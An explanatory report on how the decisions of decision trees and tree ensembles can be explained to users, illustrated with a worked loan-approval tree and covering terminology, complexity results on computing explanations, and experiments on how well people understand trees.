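# Explaining the decisions of tree-based models to users: what the survey literature covers and finds

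## What is a tree-based model, and what counts as explaining one of its decisions?

A decision tree is a model that makes a prediction through a sequence of questions about an input, where each answer leads to another question or to a result. A program learns the questions from examples, such as past loan applications and their outcomes. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. Trees and ensembles have been standard machine learning tools for decades, especially for data in tables, such as credit files and many medical records. Because these models help decide who gets a loan or a treatment, researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) look for ways to tell people why a model gave a particular answer. They commonly call a single tree explainable and an ensemble a black box, meaning a model whose workings are hidden or too large for a person to follow.

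### A loan decision, step by step

Take a lender that decides on applications with this small tree:

1. Did the applicant miss a payment in the last year?
   - No: approve if income is at least 40,000, otherwise refuse.
   - Yes: go to question 2.
2. Does the applicant have a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not?
   - No: refuse.
   - Yes: approve if income is at least 40,000, otherwise refuse.

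The first question is the root of the tree, and the results at the ends are its leaves. This tree has five leaves and four questions, counting the income question twice because it appears in two places. The properties in the questions (missed payments, guarantor, income) are the features.

For an applicant who has missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns 30,000, the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes, which leads to the question about income. Since 30,000 is less than 40,000, the result is a refusal. Every input follows exactly one route from root to leaf, called its path. This applicant's path can be written as a rule: if the applicant missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns less than 40,000, refuse.

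### How a program learns a tree

The usual procedure for learning a tree is recursive partitioning. It starts with all the training examples, picks the question that best separates the outcomes, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats this within each group. The procedure became popular in the 1980s with two programs, CART from statistics and ID3 from computer science. *Decision trees* (2023), a review of four decades of research, describes it as the core shared by learning algorithms that differ in their details.

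The program needs a measure to decide which question is best. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a manual page for a widely used software library, gives Gini impurity as a common one: H = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the share of examples in a group that have outcome k. It is 0 when all examples in the group have the same outcome and, with two outcomes, peaks at 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. A question that divides n examples into groups of n₁ and n₂ gets the score G = (n₁/n)H₁ + (n₂/n)H₂, and the program picks the question with the lowest score. Some programs use entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, instead of Gini impurity. When the outcome is a number, programs use variance.

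Suppose the lender's records hold these 100 past applications:

| Missed payment? | Guarantor? | Income at least 40,000 | Income below 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 36 approved | 4 refused |
| No | Yes | 9 approved | 1 refused |
| Yes | No | 30 refused | 10 refused |
| Yes | Yes | 5 approved | 5 refused |

Half of the applications succeeded, so the starting impurity is 0.5. The question about missed payments splits them into two groups of 50, one with 45 approvals and 5 refusals, the other with 5 and 45. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so that is the question's score. The income question scores 0.375 and the guarantor question 0.48. The missed-payments question has the lowest score, so it goes at the top of the tree. Among the 50 applicants who missed a payment, the guarantor question scores 0.10 and the income question 0.17, so the guarantor question comes next.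 The income question then settles every remaining case, which gives the loan tree above.

Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it takes the best choice at each step and never revises it. Here it missed a smaller tree that starts with income and gives the same hundred answers with only three questions, because income scored worse at the first step. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples perfectly is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Decision trees* describes a recent revival of programs that search for the optimal tree. Most software still uses the greedy method.

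Unless stopped, the procedure continues until every group is pure. On real data this tends to produce overfitting, because the last questions fit chance patterns in the sample that do not hold for new cases. One remedy is to stop early, at a maximum depth or when a group becomes too small. The scikit-learn documentation suggests a depth of three and at least five examples per leaf as initial settings. Another is to grow the full tree and then prune it. Cost-complexity pruning picks the subtree with the lowest value of R(T) + α|T|, where R(T) is the share of training examples that the tree gets wrong, |T| is the number of leaves, and α is the penalty per leaf. In the loan tree, refusing everyone who missed a payment would cause five errors per hundred examples and remove two leaves, so this pruning lowers the total once α exceeds 0.025. The pruned tree would refuse the same applicant after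 a single question, and having a guarantor would no longer help anyone.

### Forests and boosted trees

Single trees tend to be less accurate than more complex models. They are also unstable, meaning that a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. Ensembles are meant to correct both weaknesses.

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, deliberately used that variety. A random forest grows each tree on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the training examples, so some examples appear several times and about a third are left out. At each question the program may choose only from a small random group of features. The trees grow to full size without pruning. To classify a new input, each tree casts one vote and the class with the most votes wins. When the outcome is a number, the forest averages the trees' predictions. The randomness matters because voting helps only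 if the trees make different mistakes. Breiman proved that the forest's error rate is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where ρ is the average correlation between trees and s, their strength, is the average margin by which the right class beats the best wrong one in the vote. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, his forest of 100 trees got 24.4% of the test cases wrong, while its individual trees averaged 33.3%. The 33.3% is a poor guide to the error of an ordinary decision tree, because the trees in a forest are randomised and unpruned.

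Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another and adds up their outputs. Miteloudis and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *An Overview of Recent Interpretability and Explainability Approaches for Tree-Based Ensembles*, describe each new tree as a fit to the negative gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. With squared error, this amounts to the difference between the true value and the sum so far. If the first trees add up to 7 for an example whose true value is 10, the next tree trains on the difference, 3. Usually only a fraction ν of each tree's output enters the sum, and after m steps the prediction is F(x) = F₀ + νh₁(x) + … + νhₘ(x), where F₀ is a constant and h₁ to hₘ are the trees. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is a score, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. Each later tree therefore corrects the earlier ones and does not predict the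 outcome by itself. In 2023, *Decision trees* described XGBoost, a fast version of the method, as the general favourite for tabular data.

### What "explaining" refers to

Authors disagree on what to call the property that XAI is meant to provide. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions on how "interpretability" relates to "explainability". Some authors hold that an interpretable model is explainable by default because its mechanism is open. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. The rest use the words interchangeably, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) does after discussing the differences.

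Researchers who distinguish interpretability from explainability define the terms differently. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, report that "interpretability" usually refers to understanding how a model works as a whole, and "explainability" to explanations of models that people cannot understand directly. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants likewise took interpretability to concern a model's internals. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, nearly reverses the terms. He uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism that produced an output, and "interpretation" for what the output means to a person given their own purposes. If an algorithm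 rejects a rental applicant, for example, the explanation is an equation with its coefficients and a threshold, while the interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should establish one.

The differences behind this disagreement are real, and separate names make them easier to distinguish. This report therefore uses "explainability" for both words and four other pairs of terms to mark the differences.

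A local explanation accounts for one prediction, as the applicant's path through the loan tree does. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole, as a drawing of the full tree does. In Burkart and Huber's formal definitions, a global explanation procedure takes a model and a set of data, while a local one takes a model, a single input and the prediction for that input. The resulting local explanation holds only for that input and others close to it.

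An explanation may also be built in or post hoc. It is built in when the model is transparent, meaning that a person can read and follow the model's structure. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure after training. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), also from NIST, counts decision trees among the models that are themselves the explanation. Burkart and Huber are stricter. They hold that even a readable model needs a further step to extract an explanation from it, and that the path through a tree is one such explanation. On their view, even with a readable tree of five leaves, someone still has to decide what to tell the applicant.

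Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-specific method uses the model's internal structure, for example by counting how often the trees in a forest split on income. A model-agnostic method only submits inputs and reads the outputs. For example, it might raise the applicant's income in steps until the answer changes. This works on any model, including one that a vendor keeps secret, but it gives direct evidence only about the inputs it has tried. The surveys base much of their classification on these first three pairs.

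The last pair concerns quality. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and comprehensibility is how well a given person can follow and use it. Phillips and colleagues treat them as separate requirements, which they call "explanation accuracy" and "meaningful". If the lender tells the applicant that it does not lend to people under 25, the statement is clear and may be plausible, meaning convincing to the person who hears it. But it is unfaithful, because the loan tree contains no question about age. A printout of every path that an application takes through a forest of 500 trees would be faithful, but hardly anyone could use it.

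Phillips and colleagues add that the two requirements can conflict, because the detail that makes an explanation accurate can make it too hard for some readers, while a short, clear explanation leaves things out. A short explanation is sometimes appropriate, as when a tornado warning omits the meteorology. They also distinguish faithfulness from the accuracy of the decision. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but an explanation of how the tree reached it can still be faithful. Researchers can compute some measures of faithfulness, such as fidelity, which is how often a simpler stand-in agrees with the original model. To measure comprehensibility, they need to test people, who answer timed questions or give ratings.

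### Who asks for an explanation

Those tests need the right people. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that asking whether a system is interpretable makes sense only with a particular person or role in mind, and they work out the roles for several cases, including a loan application.

The developer who built the model wants to know how it works and which features it uses, to find faults and improve it. A developer might ask why the loan tree sets a threshold at 40,000 and whether the records of missed payments are reliable. A domain expert, such as a credit analyst, knows lending but not machine learning, and wants to compare the model with what lenders already know. The analyst might ask whether it makes sense that a guarantor cannot make up for a low income. Burkart and Huber warn against oversimplifying explanations for domain experts, because a doctor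 who prefers precise diagnoses, for example, may be offended by a vague explanation.

The decision-maker is responsible for the result and wants to know whether to rely on the model's output. In a bank, Tomsett and colleagues assign this role to the senior staff who set the lending rules. They treat the employee at the counter as an operator, who enters the data and passes on the answer. The person affected wants to know why the lender refused and how to challenge the refusal or get a different answer next time.

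American law gives some weight to that last interest. Under the credit rules that Broniatowski cites, a lender that turns someone down must disclose the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rules therefore require a faithful explanation for the applicant, who is the person least able to check it.

In this report, an end user is anyone without training in machine learning who acts on a decision or is affected by it. This includes the applicant, the employee at the counter and usually the credit analyst. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) groups people more broadly, putting a tool's end users, the company director and the clients into a single community of users. That is too coarse for explanations, since the employee needs to know whether the refusal is sound and the applicant needs to know what to do about it. *Bridging the Transparency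 Gap* (2023) adopts a scheme by Langer and colleagues that is more useful here because it separates users, deployers and affected parties.

These people's interests can also clash. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that regulators and auditors may insist on a degree of formality that conflicts with the simplicity end users look for. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may not want its applicants to understand the system too well, for fear that they will game it. For example, an applicant who learns that the income threshold is 40,000 has a reason to report an income of 40,000.

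## Why are single decision trees considered explainable and forests not?

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001), the inventor of random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because he thought it would take an enormous effort to trace how 100 trees arrive at a vote.

Breiman supported the grades for prediction by comparing forests with single CART trees on ten data sets. The forest made fewer errors on all ten. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes cases.

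He supported the A+ in interpretability with an anecdote. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal courts, and he showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted the time from arraignment to sentencing. One question in the tree separated out "District N", where cases took longer. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had understood that question without help, but it was one question out of a large tree and it confirmed something he already believed, so the story is weak evidence that people can follow whole trees.

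### The case for trees

Single decision trees are usually considered explainable because each prediction comes from a fairly short series of simple tests, an argument that *Decision trees* repeats. Freitas, in a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classification models, adds that a drawing shows a tree's structure, that each path uses only a few of the available features, and that a tree converts easily into rules. The loan tree gives five rules, one for each leaf.

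A visible structure also lets people find faults. *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees* (Nanfack, Temple and Frénay, 2022) shows a tree trained on German credit records in which one question concerns the applicant's sex. Anyone looking at the drawing can find that question and object to it. In a forest, the same question might appear in some of several hundred trees, and finding it would not show how often it changed a decision.

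In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, and a model can be tested for each.

A model has **simulatability** if a person can take it and an input and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. The loan tree easily meets this standard because no path has more than three questions. Lipton points out that the total size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of its paths. A tree in which every path has ten questions has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 questions. A person can follow one applicant through it in a minute or so but cannot keep the whole tree in mind, so it still provides a local explanation but no longer a global one. In a forest of 100 such trees, a single prediction requires answering 1,000 questions and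 counting the votes.

A model is **decomposable** if each of its features, questions and calculations has an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a node that stands for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A random forest is about as decomposable as a single tree because it consists of the same kind of questions. Boosted trees are less decomposable because their leaves hold corrections to a running total, which mean little on their own.

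**Algorithmic transparency** means that people understand the training procedure well enough to know how it will behave on new data. Lipton gives the linear model as an example, because its training provably reaches a unique solution. Greedy tree learning and random forest training are both easy to describe, so this criterion hardly separates single trees from forests.

The main difference between trees and forests is therefore simulatability, which depends on size. Lipton likewise concludes that decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable and that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still use his tests. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of models commonly considered interpretable, limits the depth of its trees so that they count as simulatable.

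In their 2019 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues turn the tests into nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. A small tree with anonymous features such as "V17" fits that scheme poorly, because a reader can work through its questions without knowing what they mean.

Breiman's F is also too harsh for some purposes. *Decision trees* distinguishes between understanding a full model, aspects of it such as which features matter, a single prediction, and the reasoning process behind a prediction. It rates random forests as highly interpretable on aspects of the model and the reasoning process, because each tree follows simple questions and the forest then counts the trees' votes. Breiman himself argued that the goal of an analysis is accurate information and that a model does not have to be simple to supply it. That may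 satisfy a statistician who wants to know which features matter, but it is less help to a loan applicant who wants to understand a single prediction.

### Where single trees fall short

Standard learning programs often produce trees that are too large to read. Nanfack and colleagues review methods that limit a tree's size or depth during training, and they cite a 2009 study by Bessiere and colleagues in which limiting size made the trees half as large and more accurate. Even a small tree may not convince its users. Nanfack and colleagues report that doctors compare a tree's questions with their own medical knowledge and reject the entire tree if its rules do not match.

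The features can also be obscure. One question in the German credit tree is "sex <= 0.5", which makes sense only if the reader knows which sex 0 stands for. A programmer can fix that with better labels, but labels don't help when a feature is itself the output of a complicated calculation.

Instability is a deeper problem. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on test cases. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. Two different trees also fit the loan records. The greedy procedure puts missed payments at the top, while the smaller tree starts with income and gives the same answers. Both trees refuse the applicant who has missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns 30,000, but one asks three questions and the other asks one.

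An explanation from either tree is faithful to that tree, but it is poor evidence about which facts matter most in lending. A lender that retrains its tree every month might also give the same applicant different reasons for the same refusal. Breiman found that combining many competing models reduces this instability. Combining trees therefore makes a forest more stable, but it also removes the single path that a user could read.

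Some simple rules are also hard to represent with a decision tree. Suppose a lender wants to refuse everyone whose debts exceed their income. An ordinary tree cannot compare debts with income directly, because each question compares one feature with a fixed number. It has to approximate the diagonal line between approval and refusal with a staircase. If incomes and debts are spread evenly over the same range, a tree that divides income into 25 equal bands and sets one debt limit for each band needs 50 leaves and still gets 1% of applicants wrong. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, use the boundary y = x to make this point, and describe the resulting rules as no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network, even though every path is traceable. Oblique trees, whose questions can combine several features, can express the lender's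 rule in one question, but their questions are generally harder to read.

### What a vote does to the path

Suppose the lender replaces its tree with three trees of one question each and goes with the majority. The same applicant gets these votes:

| Tree | Approves if | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Income | income is at least 40,000 | refuse |
| Missed payment | no missed payment in the last year | refuse |
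| Guarantor | the applicant has a guarantor | approve |

The forest refuses the loan by two votes to one, and no single path explains the refusal. The path through the income tree gives the rule "income below 40,000, so refuse", but without the missed payment, the applicant would be approved by two votes to one despite the low income. The path through the guarantor tree leads to approval. A correct explanation has to combine two trees, because low income and a missed payment together produce two refusals, which are a majority whatever the third tree's vote.

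If the applicant had no guarantor either, all three trees would vote to refuse. Any two of the three facts would then be enough to explain the result, and the lender would have to choose which pair to report.

This small ensemble is still easy to understand because it amounts to a rule that is easy to remember, which is to refuse applicants who have at least two of three marks against them. When hundreds of trees vote, each with many questions, and no such rule sums them up, finding a correct explanation requires a search by a computer program.

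### How hard is the search?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of models by how hard that search is. They choose a question that an explanation should answer and work out how the effort of answering it grows with the size of the model. The question is easy if the effort grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, which computer scientists call polynomial time. One kind of model is "more c-interpretable" than another for a given question if the question belongs to a strictly easier complexity class for the first kind than for the second.

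Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees with linear models and neural networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles, including random forests and boosted trees. Both teams present their proofs for yes-or-no features, so income here means whether the applicant earns at least 40,000.

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values from one input that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. To check one in a single tree, a program removes every branch that contradicts those values and checks whether all the remaining leaves give the same prediction. In the original loan tree, "missed a payment and has no guarantor" is sufficient for a refusal because the only remaining leaf is a refusal. "Missed a payment" alone is not sufficient, since three leaves remain and one is an approval.

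In an ensemble, crossing out branches may leave several leaves open in each tree. The program then has to show that no input can reach a combination of open leaves that would change the outcome of the vote. This problem is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to verify, but no known method is always fast at showing that none exists.

For a single tree, Barceló and colleagues describe a method that finds the smallest change that would flip the decision, working from the leaves up to the root. For a refused applicant, each node's score is the number of changes needed to reach approval from there. An approval leaf scores 0 and a refusal leaf scores infinity. A question's score is the smaller of two numbers: the score of the branch that matches the applicant's actual answer, and 1 plus the score of the other branch. For the applicant with a guarantor and an income of 30,000, both income questions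 in the loan tree score 1. The guarantor question also scores 1, and so does the root, because its other branch would give 2. One change, a higher income, is therefore enough. The program visits each node only once.

The method fails for an ensemble because a change that makes one tree vote for the desired outcome may make another vote against it. Finding a change that works for the whole ensemble is NP-complete, which means a proposed change is quick to verify, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

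Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree. For example, a tree might refuse an applicant who has missed a payment, has no guarantor and earns 30,000. The pair "missed a payment, no guarantor" is a minimal sufficient reason, because neither value is sufficient without the other. But "income below 40,000" is also sufficient, and shorter.

Finding some minimal reason is easy. A program starts with all the values and drops them one at a time, as long as the remaining set stays sufficient. But if it drops income first, it ends with the pair and never finds the shorter reason. To be sure of finding the smallest reason, it may have to search more than a billion sets when there are 30 features. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest reason is NP-complete for a single tree. For an ensemble it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because even checking whether one set is sufficient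 is coNP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

The table summarises these results and adds a question about probability.

| Question | Single tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | polynomial | NP-complete |
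| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What share of all inputs with these values get the same result? | polynomial | #P-complete (the counting counterpart of NP) |

Bassan and colleagues also find a gap for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Single trees are computationally easier to explain on every question they examined. All these gaps depend on P ≠ NP and related conjectures, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

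### Why fewer trees help and smaller trees do not

Bassan and colleagues show that a forest remains difficult to explain even if every tree stays below a fixed size, because a vote among small trees can express very complicated rules.

Their construction, which adapts an earlier proof by Izza and Marques-Silva, can be illustrated with a lender that approves anyone who meets at least one of n conditions, such as "high income, no missed payment and a guarantor". For each condition, the forest has a small tree that approves exactly the applicants who meet it. It also has n − 1 trees that approve everyone, for a total of 2n − 1. If an applicant meets at least one condition, at least n trees vote to approve, which is a majority. If the applicant meets none, only the n − 1 trees that approve everyone do so, and the forest refuses.

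To check that some set of values guarantees approval, a program must now show that every way of filling in the remaining features meets at least one of the conditions. This is a classic coNP-complete problem even when each condition involves only three features and so needs a tree with only three questions.

Trees with a single yes-or-no question are an exception. Their votes add up, as in the three-tree example, so the ensemble is equivalent to a linear model, which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues proved that the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason are easy to find for such a model. The program only has to rank the features by how strongly they support the decision.

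Reducing the number of trees works better. Every input ends in exactly one leaf of each tree, so k trees with m leaves each allow at most mᵏ combinations of leaves. A program can list them all, discard those whose conditions contradict each other, and count the votes for the rest. Three trees with 100 leaves each give up to a million combinations, which a computer can easily list. A hundred trees with three leaves each also have 300 leaves in total but give up to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations.

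For a fixed number of trees, the questions in the table therefore take polynomial time to answer, except for finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for one tree. Polynomial time can still be slow, because five trees with 1,000 leaves each give 10¹⁵ combinations.

Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones if the goal is to compute explanations. The advice is doubtful for human readers, since deep trees fail Lipton's test. Using fewer trees may also reduce accuracy, because a forest relies on many different trees to cancel out each other's mistakes.

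### What the complexity results leave out

The results describe the worst case, and real forests are often easier to handle. *Decision trees* cites a 2021 method by Parmentier and Vidal that finds the smallest realistic change in seconds for ensembles with hundreds of trees and more than fifty features. A particular lender may therefore still be able to explain its forest, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

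The ranking of models also depends on the question. The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model and hard to find for a tree, but the reverse is true of counting the inputs that get a given result. Barceló and colleagues therefore could not rank either model above the other. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, found that some explanations are harder to compute for a set of if-then rules than for a decision tree, although the rules look at least as simple. They conclude that a model is not simply interpretable or uninterpretable, because some kinds of explanation may be easy to compute for it and others very hard.

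Even a single tree can become hard to explain if the definition of an explanation changes slightly. A strict sufficient reason must hold for every possible input, which can make it very long, so some researchers accept a set of values that gives the same prediction with, say, 95% probability. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for one tree, because adding a value can lower the probability. Of the lender's 100 past applications, 50 were refused, but of the 20 with a guarantor, only 6 were. Adding "has a guarantor" to an explanation of a refusal therefore weakens it. A set that misses the required probability may contain a smaller set that reaches it, so dropping values one at a time may not find a minimal set.

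The same study finds that ensembles are as easy to explain as single trees when the explanation is global. Such an explanation is a set of features that is enough to preserve the model's predictions with a given average probability over a fixed set of data. Adding a feature never lowers this average, so dropping features one at a time again finds a minimal set, and does so in polynomial time for any model, including forests and neural networks.

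None of these results measures comprehensibility, which would require experiments with people. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to human judgement, and they do not present theirs as definitive. Their measure puts a tree with a million leaves in the same class as the loan tree, because a computer can find the smallest change in either within seconds. Replacing every feature name with a random code would make the explanation meaningless to an applicant but would not affect the measure.

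## How well do people understand decision trees in experiments?

Researchers test comprehensibility by giving people a model and asking them to use it. They usually record the share of correct answers and the time each answer takes, and many also ask how hard the questions felt or which model seemed clearer. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes applying it to new cases. Ratings are easier to collect, but people can misread a tree that they rate as clear.

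### Trees compared with tables, rules and text

Allahyari and Lavesson ran one of the first experiments in 2011. They showed students pairs of models, which were either trees or sets of rules, and asked which was easier to understand. Later accounts differ on whether there were 50 or 100 students. The students generally found trees more understandable than rules, but the effect of size depended on the subject. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the students preferred larger models for a data set on labour, which they probably knew something about, and smaller ones for a data set on contact lenses, which they probably did not. Allahyari and Lavesson suggested that extra steps can help people who already know the subject. The students never had to use the models, so the experiment measured only their impressions.

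In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions can combine several features. Business students who had never worked with any of these formats used them to classify cases, check statements against a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on accuracy, speed and the students' confidence in their answers, and the students voted them the easiest to use.

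In a decision table of this kind, exactly one row applies to each case. The loan tree becomes:

| Missed payment? | Guarantor? | Income at least 40,000? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | either | Yes | approve |
| No | either | No | refuse |
| Yes | No | either | refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | approve |
| Yes | Yes | No | refuse |

The table's five rows are the five leaves of the tree, so both contain the same information. If people do better with the table, the reason must be the format. This experiment therefore gives little support to the usual claim that trees are the easiest models to read, although the participants were all novices from one field and the models had only two possible outcomes. The students were also slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models, but the effect was weak in parts of the study.

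In other experiments, the formats ranked differently. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one by Subramanian and colleagues in which people simulated investment strategies better with a tree than with a table. It also describes an experiment in which people picked out specific conditions better with structured if-then text than with either a tree or a table. The best format seems to depend on the reader's task.

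Understanding also depends on the reader. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people recruited online predicted what a computer agent would do from a description of its decision rules. They scored 2.5 points higher on average with a tree than with a text version. But participants with little computing experience, the group most end users belong to, predicted better from the text. Participants also preferred text to trees, even though they scored lower with it overall. One lay participant in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanation formats, called the tree "the most logical one", though.

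### What people can do with a small tree

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed experiment on trees alone. Its online survey had 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. The subject was chosen to be familiar, and the trees were small, with 3 to 11 leaves. Of the 69 respondents, 52 finished the survey: 26 computing students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists. The other 17 answered only the questions on classifying animals. Respondents had to get a practice question right before each task.

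Four of the tasks had correct answers:

- **Classify:** find the class that the tree gives to an animal.
- **Explain:** say which of an animal's properties would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which are irrelevant for the tree to put it in a different class.
- **Validate:** check whether the tree agrees with a statement, such as that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe.
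- **Discover:** find the property that is unusual for a class, such as being unable to fly for a bird.

| Task | Questions | Correct answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Validate | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

Almost everyone could follow a path through the tree to its end. People found it harder to say what would lead to a different result, which is what a refused loan applicant is likely to ask. Experts got 96% of the explain questions right and students 83%. The gap was wider on the discover task, at 89% against 64%, and disappeared on the validate task. The students had all taken at least an introductory course in data mining, so these scores are weak evidence of how well people with no training would do.

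Piltaver and colleagues also asked what makes a question about a tree difficult. The most important factor was question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to find the answer. In the loan tree, an applicant with no missed payments reaches a leaf after two questions, while one with a missed payment and a guarantor needs three. In the classify task, when question depth increased but the tree's size and shape stayed fixed, people took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and found the question significantly harder in 16 of 18. Accuracy stayed the same in that task and tended to fall with depth in the others, but the drop was not statistically significant.

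The number of leaves had a weaker effect on time and perceived difficulty. It mattered more in the validate and discover tasks, where people had to look through a larger part of the tree. So for someone who wants to know about one decision, path length matters more than the size of the whole tree. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top so that most people need only a short path.

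### Size, names and layout

The survey also asked people to rate 11 whole trees from very easy to very difficult to understand. The number of leaves had the strongest correlation with the average rating, at 0.97. The correlation was 0.88 for the total number of nodes (questions and leaves together), 0.57 for the depth of the tree and only 0.17 for the number of branches per question. Because there were only 11 trees and the ratings were averaged over all respondents, 0.97 probably overstates how well the number of leaves would predict one person's rating of a new tree.

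A count of leaves also doesn't reflect how many examples end up at each leaf. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose two other measures. The first, c₁ = Σ wₗdₗ, is the weighted sum of the leaves' depths, where dₗ is the depth of leaf l and wₗ is its weight. The second, c₂, replaces the depth of each leaf with the total number of branches at the questions on the way to it. With equal weights, the correlation with the ratings was 0.74 for c₁ and 0.90 for c₂. Weighting each leaf by the share of examples that end there raised the correlation for c₂ to 0.94.

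Weighting each leaf by the number of applicants who reach it can change which tree looks simpler. The original loan tree has five leaves, with depths of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 12. The smaller tree, which starts with income, has four leaves, with depths of 1, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 9. The smaller tree is simpler by both leaf count and total depth. But of the lender's 100 past applicants, 90 reach a leaf of the original tree after two questions and 10 after three, an average of 2.1. In the smaller tree, 20 need one question, 45 need two and 35 need three, an average of 2.15. The smaller tree is easier to take in as a whole, but the original is very slightly quicker on average.

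In the last task, respondents saw two versions of a tree side by side and said which was more comprehensible and by how much, from 0 (no difference) to 3 (much more comprehensible).

| Version that people preferred | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram | plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | random names | 1.54 |
| Coloured diagram | simpler diagram without colour coding | 1.1 |
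| Short branches on the left, long ones on the right | random order | 0.56 |

Depth made almost no difference when the number of leaves stayed the same, with an average of 0.15. Many people had a clear preference for either two or three branches per question, but they were evenly split between the two.

Each comparison rests on a single pair of trees, and respondents had already answered dozens of questions using the coloured diagrams, which may have made those diagrams look clearer. The result for names is easier to believe, and it fits the complaint about coded questions such as "sex <= 0.5". People were also slower and less accurate when they had to check a negated statement, and negation had a larger effect than depth or the number of leaves.

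### Larger trees and people without training

Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to trees much larger than the ones in their survey.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) tested decision trees with no depth limit. They recruited 1,000 people online who had finished at least high school, and analysed responses from the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had answered as well as they could. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability) and a small neural network. For each model, participants worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input and then for a slightly changed version of it.

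| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did best with the tree on every measure. But they only had to compare numbers to use the tree, while the other two models required them to multiply and add decimals, so the experiment partly tested arithmetic. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect both the models and how they were presented.

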